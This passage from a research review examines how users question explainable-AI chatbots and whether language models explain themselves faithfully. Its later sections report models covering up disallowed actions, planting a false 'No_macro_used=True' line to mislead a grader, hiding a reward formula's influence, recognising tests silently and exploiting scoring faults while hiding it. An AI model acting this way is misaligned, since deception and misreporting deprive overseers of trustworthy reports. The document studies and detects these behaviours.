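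where p is the chance that the answer will be useful, V is the value of a useful answer, and c is the cost of asking, including the effort of thinking up the question and reading the reply. Let V be 5 and c be 1.

| Possible question | Chance of a useful answer | Chance × value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why 31? | 0.8 | 4 | Ask |
| What would bring me to 50? | 0.5 | 2.5 | Ask |
| Is this true for everyone? | 0.15 | 0.75 | Stop |

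With these figures, the applicant stops when the chance that the next question will be useful falls below 0.2. Suppose the system shows the last question on a button, which reduces the effort of asking to 0.2. The question's expected value is 0.75, so the applicant presses the button. If the next question has only a 0.03 chance of being useful, its expected value is 0.15, and the applicant stops after one extra turn even if that question also has a button.

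The applicant's estimate of the chance can be wrong. Someone who has misread the −8 may believe that there is almost nothing left to learn and put the chance at 0.1 when it is 0.6. They then expect another answer to be worth 0.5 points when its expected value is 3, so they stop asking and lose an expected 2 points, after subtracting the effort of asking. A button would help this person too, because it reduces that effort to 0.2 points, which is less than the 0.5 they expect to gain. Making questions easier to ask can therefore partly make up for a false sense of understanding, even if the applicant doesn't notice the mistake before asking.

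A log doesn't record any of these three quantities. It shows only that the person stopped, which could have happened for at least six reasons:

| Reason for stopping | In terms of the rule | Credit applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Need met | Another answer has little value | Has learned that reapplying this month is pointless |
| False sense of understanding | The person underestimates the chance of learning something useful | Takes the −8 as a reason to open an account |
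| Effort | Asking costs too much | Doesn't want to type another question on a phone |
| Failed answers | Earlier replies have lowered the expected chance | Has twice received a reply to a different question |
| Nothing left to ask | No question comes to mind, so there is nothing to weigh up | Never thinks of asking about other applicants |
| Limits set by the study | The researchers' rules override the decision | Has to ask five questions before moving on |

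A person can stop asking for several reasons at once. An applicant who has received two useless replies may still have a question but no longer think it worth typing.

### Studies with a required minimum

The online test of the Explanation Navigator has the most precise question counts, but they mostly reflect how many questions participants were required to ask. Xuan and colleagues required everyone in the two chat groups to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, or ten in all. People whose chatbot only disclosed the scope of the explanation asked 11.4 on average, and people with the full Navigator asked 12.1, only about one or two more than the minimum.

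The two groups asked similar numbers of questions. About 77.5% of all the questions went beyond the scope of the explanation on the screen. The full Navigator often answered such questions with another explanation, while the restricted chatbot told users only why the current one couldn't help. These failed answers might have made the restricted group leave sooner, or ask more questions as they tried again. But participants had to ask at least ten questions, so neither effect had much chance to appear.

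The 77.5% may also overstate how often people would ask such questions on their own, because the required minimum encouraged them to explore what the explanation could and couldn't support. A language model sorted the questions, and Xuan and colleagues treat the results as exploratory. When people asked questions beyond the scope of a feature attribution, they most often wanted to know what the applicant should change; with ICE curves, they most often wanted to know which inputs mattered most. In the full Navigator group, 65.2% of out-of-scope questions led to another explanation. The rest were mainly about terminology or the model in general.

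He and colleagues used a less visible minimum in their loan study. Participants had to see two types of explanation in each conversation, but learned this only if they tried to move on too early. Those early attempts are closer to a natural stopping point than the final message is, so counting them would show how many people had wanted to leave sooner.

In the menu chat, people opened an average of 13.5 partial dependence plots over the ten loan applications. These plots show how the model's output changes on average as one input varies. Each application's conversation also had to include at least one other type of explanation, so the average total was at least 23.5, or about 2.4 per application. In the version of the chat that brought up people's own criteria, they opened an average of 14.1 plots, so the average total was at least 24.1.

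Such figures partly reflect the layout of the menu. In the GPT-4 chat, where the suggested questions appeared in random order and people could also type their own, the average fell to 3.6 plots. People used feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and the tool for trying out changes significantly more often than in the menu chats. He and colleagues suspect that the menu's fixed order influenced what people chose.

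The 61 people in the GPT-4 group sent 1,946 messages, or about 3.2 per application. Some of these were greetings, and others asked for GPT-4's own opinion of the applicant. Only a few people requested more than three explanations for an application, and after seeing one type they tended to move on to another. About 40% of the messages were questions the system had suggested. This fits the idea that people ask more when asking takes little effort, but clicking suggestions was also the quickest way to reach the required two explanations.

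The payments gave people little reason to continue. Participants received £4 for a study that He and colleagues expected to take 30 minutes, plus 5p for each correct decision. Another explanation that raised the chance of a correct decision by ten percentage points was therefore worth half a penny, while a minute of a participant's time was worth about 13p at the planned rate of £8 an hour. Someone who cared only about money would have stopped as soon as the software allowed, whatever they had understood. A real applicant who could get a loan by asking one more question would have much more reason to ask it.

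Longer conversations were not clearly more engaging either. The GPT-4 group spent almost twice as long on the study as the dashboard group, but their average engagement ratings did not differ significantly (3.44 out of 5 for GPT-4 and 3.33 for the dashboard).

### People who asked less and learned less

Mindlin and colleagues tested everyone before and after the explanations of the income model, so they could compare the questions people asked with what those people had learned. From the 53 people in the interactive group, they picked 15 whose scores had risen by at least 3 and 15 whose scores had stayed the same or fallen.

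The people who had improved most asked more questions, especially about what would happen if a single attribute changed. They typically began by asking which attributes mattered most and then looked at individual ones. The people who had not improved asked shorter sequences of questions and more often stopped after general ones. When they did ask about single attributes, they more often started there, without an overview.

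A credit applicant who followed the shorter pattern would leave after "Why 31?" without asking about an eighth account.

Both groups rated the explanations of single changes as the least useful, although the people who improved most used them more. If these explanations helped, people underestimated them, as the applicant in the invented example underestimates the chance of a useful answer. Designers who chose suggested questions by popularity would then put less helpful ones first.

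But the comparison does not show that asking more questions caused the improvement. Attentive people may both ask more and learn more. Someone who did well in the first test had less room to improve and could end up in the low group despite understanding the model. With 15 people in each group, a few unusual conversations could also change the pattern. An experiment could suggest a question about a single attribute to randomly chosen users after their first general question, then compare their test scores with everyone else's.

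The shorter conversations also have several possible explanations. Mindlin and colleagues mention that online participants tend to finish quickly, which would mean they stopped to save effort. But the researchers offered an extra payment to the top 10% in the final test, so participants had some reason to keep learning. People may also have believed the general answers were enough. The test shows that those in the low group had not improved, but not whether they knew this when they stopped.

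### The Titanic chatbot

People who tried the Titanic chatbot could leave whenever they liked. The 621 dialogues that Kuźba and Biecek analysed contained 5,675 user messages, an average of 9.1 per dialogue. The median was 7 and the longest dialogue had 83. A few very long dialogues raised the average above the median.

A dialogue of seven messages may contain fewer than seven questions about the model, because some messages only supplied details about the passenger. A user who entered age, gender, ticket class, fare and port of embarkation one at a time would send five messages before asking anything. Others supplied several details at once or played a ready-made passenger. Entering details by message helps explain how the dialogues could be fairly long when at least 41% of them contained none of the types of question that the researchers counted.

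Kuźba and Biecek removed dialogues with fewer than three user messages, so the earliest stopping points are missing. That was reasonable for a study of what people ask, but it makes the average conversation look longer. If another 200 visitors had each sent one message and left, the average would have been 7.2 instead of 9.1. Those visitors might have been the least satisfied, or they might just have wanted to see what the chatbot was.

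The researchers looked for requests to explore a chart that the chatbot had displayed and for questions about people similar to the user, but found neither. People may have understood the charts, ignored them, or not realised that they could ask about them. In Zhang and colleagues' later study, nearly half of the questions were about the explanation on the screen, but those participants had been specifically invited to discuss it.

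A closer reading of each dialogue's last exchange could separate some of these possibilities. If the chatbot misunderstood the user's last question, the failed answer is a likely reason the user left. If the last reply was correct, the user may have been satisfied or bored, or may have misunderstood the answer.

### Questions about hotel recommendations

*Conversational review-based explanations for recommender systems* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2021) reports a Wizard-of-Oz study of what people ask when they can phrase questions freely. Twenty people named the five things that mattered most to them in a hotel, received six recommendations, and could ask about the recommendations in a chat box. A researcher answered with prepared replies based on guests' reviews, such as the share of positive comments about a hotel's location.

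The participants asked 81 questions, an average of 4.05 each (standard deviation 2.14). Most often, they asked for a fact about one hotel, such as whether it had a pool (29 questions). In another 14 questions, they asked why the system had recommended a hotel. They rarely asked about the data the system used, and never about its accuracy. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler suggest that the recommendations seemed reasonable, that choosing a hotel carries little risk, and that people cared more about other guests' opinions than about how the system worked. If so, many people stopped asking without learning about the system because they didn't need to know about it.

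They also counted a question as a follow-up if its wording depended on the earlier conversation, either because it contained a pronoun or a phrase such as "the hotel", or because it left out part of a sentence. By this test, "And what if it were lower?" is a follow-up, but "Should I open more accounts?" is not, even when the −8 prompted it, because it makes sense on its own. Counts based on wording can therefore miss questions that people thought of only because of the previous answer.

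The researchers' planned methods could not directly answer about 17% of the questions. One person asked whether a hotel had upgraded its wi-fi since the reviews, received a percentage of positive comments about the wi-fi, and wrote back, "That doesn't answer my question". The complaint shows that people don't always leave after a failed answer. A designer who looked only at the number of turns would count it as further engagement.

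The average of four questions has its own limits. Participants knew that the researchers might refuse payment if they didn't use the chat properly, so leaving without asking a question could lose them money. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler dropped 12 of the 32 people because they had failed checks or had not really used the chat, which again removes early stops. Everyone could also open a page with photos and reviews of each hotel, so a person who stopped asking in the chat may have continued searching there.

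### When the chatbot sets the length

Conversation length can also depend on the system. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, built two chatbots with GPT-4. One answered immediately, and the other first asked the user 3, 5 or 7 clarifying questions. Each of the 24 participants asked each chatbot three assigned questions, but each number of clarifying questions was tested on only eight people.

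The assigned questions came from Reddit. Earlier raters had judged some well suited to a conversation, such as whether any bad situation can be turned into a good one, and others poorly suited, such as where to watch a particular television series.

| Measure | No clarifying questions | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questions suited to conversation (1 to 5) | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
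| Satisfaction, questions poorly suited to conversation (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |
| Number of clarifying questions, suited (1 = not enough, 5 = too many) | – | 3.11 | 2.71 | 3.75 |
| Number of clarifying questions, poorly suited (1 = not enough, 5 = too many) | – | 3.33 | 3.60 | 3.42 |

For questions suited to conversation, people were more satisfied after seven clarifying questions than after none (p = 0.041). This is weak evidence, because the longest condition had only 12 conversations and there were many comparisons. Three or five clarifying questions brought no benefit. For poorly suited questions, people were most satisfied when the chatbot answered at once. Crowd workers who read the conversations saw no large differences in quality between shorter and longer ones.

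The ratings also show that people can be satisfied without wanting to continue. After seven clarifying questions about a suitable topic, people were the most satisfied, but their ratings of the number of questions also leaned furthest towards "too many". Pilot sessions with ten or more clarifying questions lasted over an hour and a half and tired the participants. One participant preferred the immediate version "if I'm in a rush to get a quick answer" and the longer one when there was time to talk.

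"Why 31?" seems closer to the questions that need an immediate answer, while deciding whether to contest a refusal might benefit from some discussion. But the study can't show when users would choose to stop, because Huang and colleagues fixed the number of clarifying questions in advance. The participants mainly answered these questions instead of asking their own, so seven such turns are not comparable with seven questions to a model.

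### Telling the reasons apart

Each study gives researchers a way to recognise some reasons for stopping, but none covers all six:

| Study | What researchers can recognise | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Navigator | The effect of the minimum, because the averages lie just above it | Reasons for stopping after the required questions |
| Loan decisions | Attempts to leave before the minimum, and confidence in wrong decisions | Effort, needs met and having nothing left to ask |
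| Income model | Lack of improvement after the person stopped | False understanding, effort and having nothing left to ask |
| Titanic chatbot | A last question that the chatbot failed to answer | Needs met, false understanding, effort and curiosity running out |
| Hotel recommendations | Complaints about an answer, and questions with no available answer | Needs met, effort and searching elsewhere |
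| Clarifying questions | Whether people found the conversation too long | When users would have stopped by themselves |

The loan study comes closest to detecting a false sense of understanding, because participants rated their confidence in every decision. A confident wrong decision right after a short conversation could be a sign of this. But confidence in a decision is not the same as confidence in one's understanding, since a person can understand how a model works and still judge an applicant wrongly.

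The theories suggest a more direct test. When users try to leave, a system could ask whether they got what they came for and how well they think they could predict the model's output, then give them a short simulation task. Satisfied users who predict well probably got what they needed, while those who predict badly may wrongly believe they understand the model, although some people don't need to predict anything. Dissatisfied users could say whether the answers were unhelpful or the effort was too great.

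Researchers could check those statements by changing how much effort it takes to continue. They might offer a random half of the departing users one more relevant answer with a single click. If many accept and then do better in the test, they had probably stopped because asking took too much effort or because they underestimated the answer's value. Showing a list of sample questions, as Schmude and colleagues did in their interviews, would help identify people who couldn't think of a question.

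Logs from everyday products, such as the WhatsApp chatbot that Eltigani and colleagues studied, would avoid the minimums and payments that distort the studies. But people asked the chatbot about all kinds of subjects, so its logs don't show whether they left with a correct understanding of anything in particular. Counting how many people open a "Why am I seeing this?" link would have a similar weakness, because those who ignore it may not care, may think they already know the answer, or may expect the explanation to be useless.

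A bank could learn more from its own chat because it can run the model. If an applicant leaves after hearing about the −8 and opens an eighth account the next month, the bank has some evidence of a misunderstanding, though the applicant may have needed the account for another reason.

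## Conversations in which a language model explains itself

In most of the systems described so far, one program makes the prediction and another answers questions about it, sometimes by calling explanation methods. A bank could instead give the whole application form to a language model, have it produce the score, and let the applicant question the same model. The applicant could then ask about anything on the form, but the model could also give answers about itself that no one has checked with a calculation.

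A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the conversation so far. When an applicant asks about a score, this process does not ensure that the reply describes the calculation that produced the score. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* similarly notes that the supporting details a chatbot gives with an answer are reasons to think the answer is right, but do not necessarily reflect how the model arrived at it.

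### Three sources for an answer

Suppose the language model gives our applicant the same score as before. The applicant asks, "Why 31?" and then, "Did my address matter?" The answers could come from any of these sources:

- **Self-explanation:** the model replies in its own words.
- **Explanation method:** software runs a calculation on the model, for example by changing the form and comparing the scores.
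- **Activation oracle:** a second model, trained for the purpose, answers questions about the first model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that a language model computes between taking in words and producing them.

The answers in this table are invented:

| Source | "Why 31?" | "Did my address matter?" |
|---|---|---|
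| Self-explanation | "Your late payments and your seven accounts lowered the score." | "No, I only considered your finances." |
| Explanation method | A feature attribution gives large negative contributions to the late payments and the postcode. | With a different address on the form, the score is 36. |
| Activation oracle | "The model is focusing on missed payments." | "Yes, the model has recognised a poor area." |

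Only the explanation method shows that the address changed the score. The bank would still have to repeat the comparison several times, because a language model can give different scores for the same form. The oracle's answer suggests that the model had information about the area, but not that this information affected the score. The applicant's question also mentioned the address, which may have prompted the oracle to say yes. The self-explanation is partly right about the late payments and wrong about the address, but the applicant can't tell which parts are correct.

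### LLMCheckup and KnowThyself

*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) combines self-explanations with other explanation methods. A single language model performs a task, such as checking a claim about COVID-19, translates the user's questions into commands, and writes some of the explanations. Users can request a feature attribution from one of four methods, or ask the model to write a counterfactual explanation or a rationale, which is a text justifying its output.

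LLMCheckup suggests follow-ups of the same kind as the last request, such as a rationale after a feature attribution. This encourages users to compare the two explanations, but if they conflict, users still have to decide which to believe. Counterfactual explanations are easier to check, because users can enter the model's suggested change as a new case. LLMCheckup can also search the web for information about the case, which helps users judge whether an answer is true but not whether the explanation is faithful.

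One drawback of using a single model for everything is that if it is bad at understanding questions, it will also be bad at understanding questions about itself. Wang and colleagues used 119 questions to test how well models turn questions into commands. The model first chose an operation from the full list and then filled in the details. A model with 70 billion parameters got 88% of the commands exactly right, and one with 1 billion got 64%. With guided decoding, the method TalkToModel used, the figures were 67% and 47%. Current models would probably do better. The researchers left user studies for later, and the test doesn't measure whether the rationales were faithful.

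In *KnowThyself*, Prasai, Du and colleagues (2025) again separated the model being explained from the model that explains it. The user uploads a model, such as Llama 2, and a different language model, Gemma 3, runs the conversation. The software compares each question with descriptions of four tools and picks the closest match. Two tools display the uploaded model's internal workings, one retrieves research literature, and one measures bias.

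In their example, a user asks how the model distributes its attention for the word "she", meaning how strongly it draws on each other word when processing "she". The user hasn't supplied a sentence, so Gemma writes one about Maria going to the library. A tool computes the attention, and Gemma explains the resulting chart. The user then asks, "Does my model show gender bias in how it answers questions?" The system treats this as a new task, runs the model on prompts from a standard dataset, and reports a bias score.

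That is a sensible choice, since attention in one invented sentence is weak evidence about bias. But neither answer builds on the other, so the example is closer to two separate explanations in one chat window than to a follow-up. Gemma could also misstate a chart or score, just as other language models have misstated SHAP tables. Prasai and colleagues report no tests of the choice of tool, the wording or users' understanding.

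### A model that teaches its user

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose giving the model a more active part. Agentic interpretability, as they define it, has three components:

- **Proactive assistance:** the model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore, without waiting for the right question.
- **Many turns:** the user's understanding develops over a long conversation.
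- **Mutual mental models:** the model builds a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the user build a better picture of the model.

They compare the model to a teacher who judges success by what the student has understood. One of their hypothetical examples builds on earlier research that taught chess grandmasters ideas extracted from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. In a conversational version, the model might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and then set puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone.

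This could help people who don't know what to ask. An applicant who never thought of the address might learn about it because the model mentioned it. The proposal resembles the monitoring and scaffolding that Rohlfing and colleagues described, except that the model is teaching people about itself. Kim and colleagues report no experiment. A similar prompt in Fichtel and colleagues' study did not measurably improve learning, though Llama was not explaining itself there.

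Kim and colleagues caution that a conversation may miss important behaviour because it covers only what comes up. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend what they call inspective methods, which examine the model's internals directly.

The approach also depends on a cooperative model. In 2025 they wrote that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, which they thought gave people time to catch up. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. A model that does this is less reliable when it explains its own behaviour.

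Evaluation is difficult because the user's replies are part of the method. Two people will have different conversations, so researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or change one thing at a time. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development, but they still want to test real people in the end. For this they propose choosing a property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request:

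c = f(x, y)

Here x is a new request, y is the model's output, and c records whether y is a refusal. The person sees x and predicts c, and the researchers count how often the prediction is right. This simulation task would work equally well after a static explanation.

They also warn that a model's representation of its user can change the model's behaviour in unwanted ways. Users may find it harder to doubt an explanation that suits them. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people checked recommendations less after an assistant had asked about their preferences.

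### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so it needs training examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic describe how Pan and colleagues obtained them for LatentQA, an early system of this kind. Each conversation starts with an instruction, such as to bring up a paradox about quantum mechanics. The researchers record activations from the conversation and write questions that the instruction answers, such as how the assistant engages the user. They then train a second model to answer the questions from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced the name "activation oracle", found that the answers improve if the second model is first trained to reconstruct text from activations.

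This training can only use questions whose answers researchers can find out, so the oracle has to generalise to other kinds of question, such as "Did my address matter?"

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Oracles that had first been trained to turn activations into text did better than one that had not. But rewording a question shifted scores by ±10%. One rewording changed "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which suggests an answer.

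The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Using a single narrow dataset probably made both problems worse.

Their main method doesn't take questions at all. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser, V, turns an activation h into a text, and the reconstructor, R, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average squared error:

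Error = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

Fraction explained = 1 − Error / (average of |h − mean activation|²)

A fraction of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. A text scores well if R can rebuild the activation from it. The formula doesn't directly require the text to be true, and the texts often contain false details. Given a passage about Korean history, for example, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were right more often when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens.

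Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the texts to form hypotheses and then check them in other ways. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to the output, supported this reading. The texts referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

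If a user had asked the model "Why 491?", it might have replied that the tool returned 491. If the user had asked an oracle whether the model was lying, the oracle might have said yes. The researchers argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than a reply to a direct question, because the oracle can use the question to guess the answer. This is a disadvantage of conversation, since the follow-up questions that let users pursue what interests them also reveal what answer would make sense.

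Lindsey writes that translating activations into text is proving workable and that Anthropic uses such tools as a basis for monitoring its models, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A bank that used these tools to explain rejections to applicants would have even more reason for caution.

### What models leave out

In another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

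The comparison alone shows that the formula influenced the answer, so this finding doesn't depend on the autoencoder. The researchers then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the autoencoder's texts and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. With this change, the model gave odd numbers more often, which suggests that the texts had captured something that affected its choice. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and was hard to reproduce with the public version of the model.

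A model can also describe its own work falsely. During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a programming task that prohibited macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The autoencoder's texts described this as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test as a test. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the text for any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of responses, compared with 4% in a sample of ordinary coding sessions. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. But in a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, there were more signs of recognition in the model's words than in the sampled activations.

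Nobody in these cases asked the model for its reasons and then checked the reply, so the cases show what models omit or misstate unprompted, not how often their self-explanations are false. The problem may also be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

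### What happens when people press for more

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance* describes a 2024 study in which 16 people used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer questions about facts and mathematics. Each person answered three questions with its help, then tried the same questions again using follow-ups, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong or telling it that it was wrong and should try again.

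In 44 of 47 cases, people gave the same final answer as before. In the other three, they corrected a mistake, and in two of these ChatGPT had switched to the right answer. Most answers had been right the first time, so there was little to correct. But confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some people said they were more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which a model can do whether or not the answer is right.

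The same researchers then gave 308 people prepared answers, some with an explanation and some without, and asked whether they wanted to write a follow-up question. They could not receive a reply. These are the results for answers without links to sources:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to ask more, correct answer | 71% | 28% |
| Wanted to ask more, wrong answer | 65% | 28% |
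| Agreed with a correct answer | 67% | 78% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78% | 83% |

Explanations reduced people's wish to ask more questions nearly as much when the answer was wrong as when it was right. If people react the same way when a model explains itself, they will often stop asking after a fluent first reply.

People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with population figures that imply about half. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. The study tested whether people noticed wrong answers about the world, which are easier to check than wrong accounts of how a model reached its answer.

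### Can follow-up questions expose a false explanation?

Kim and colleagues argue that follow-up questions can expose a deceptive model, because it has to stay consistent over a long conversation and each question gives it another opportunity to contradict itself. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers change its internals, for example by switching off a connection. The model would then have to reconcile its explanation with evidence it doesn't control. ChatGPT's mistakes offer some support. When it gave first 2008 and then 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, one participant noticed, asked three more rounds of questions, and reached the right answer.

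Follow-up questions may be a poor test of a language model's explanation, because the model can see everything it has already said. If it has told our applicant that the address didn't matter, it may answer "Are you sure?" with another statement consistent with the first, even if both are false. Contradictions are also hard to interpret, because language models often change their answers when someone challenges them, even when the original answer was right. An applicant who objects that the address must have mattered may get an apology and a new explanation with no better basis than the first.

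Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little understanding of why they behave as they do. Even an honest model can therefore give a false explanation, and further questions cannot reveal information the model doesn't have. Kim and colleagues hope that the user and model can work out the truth together by discussing hypothetical cases.

Questions about hypothetical cases are useful mainly because someone can check the answers by running the cases. Suppose the bank's system asks the model, "What score would you give this applicant with a different address?" and the model replies, "Still 31." The system then submits the altered form ten times, each in a new conversation, and the average score is 36. If the original form still averages 31 under the same conditions, the follow-up has exposed a false explanation. Rescoring the altered form in the original conversation would be a weaker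 test, because the model might repeat 31 to match what it had just said.

An applicant can't run this comparison alone, but the bank's chat could run it whenever someone asks whether a fact mattered. The comparison would test only the fact that was changed, so it could miss an influence that nobody had thought of.

A model's activations can suggest where to look for the cause of odd behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated agents access to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known faults in the program that scored its answers, and to hide this. In a typical successful investigation, the agent asked for a recipe and got one with unexpected chocolate in it. It then read the autoencoder's texts, which linked the chocolate to a known fault in the scoring program. The explanation therefore came from the model's activations rather than its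 reply. Agents with these texts found the cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible.
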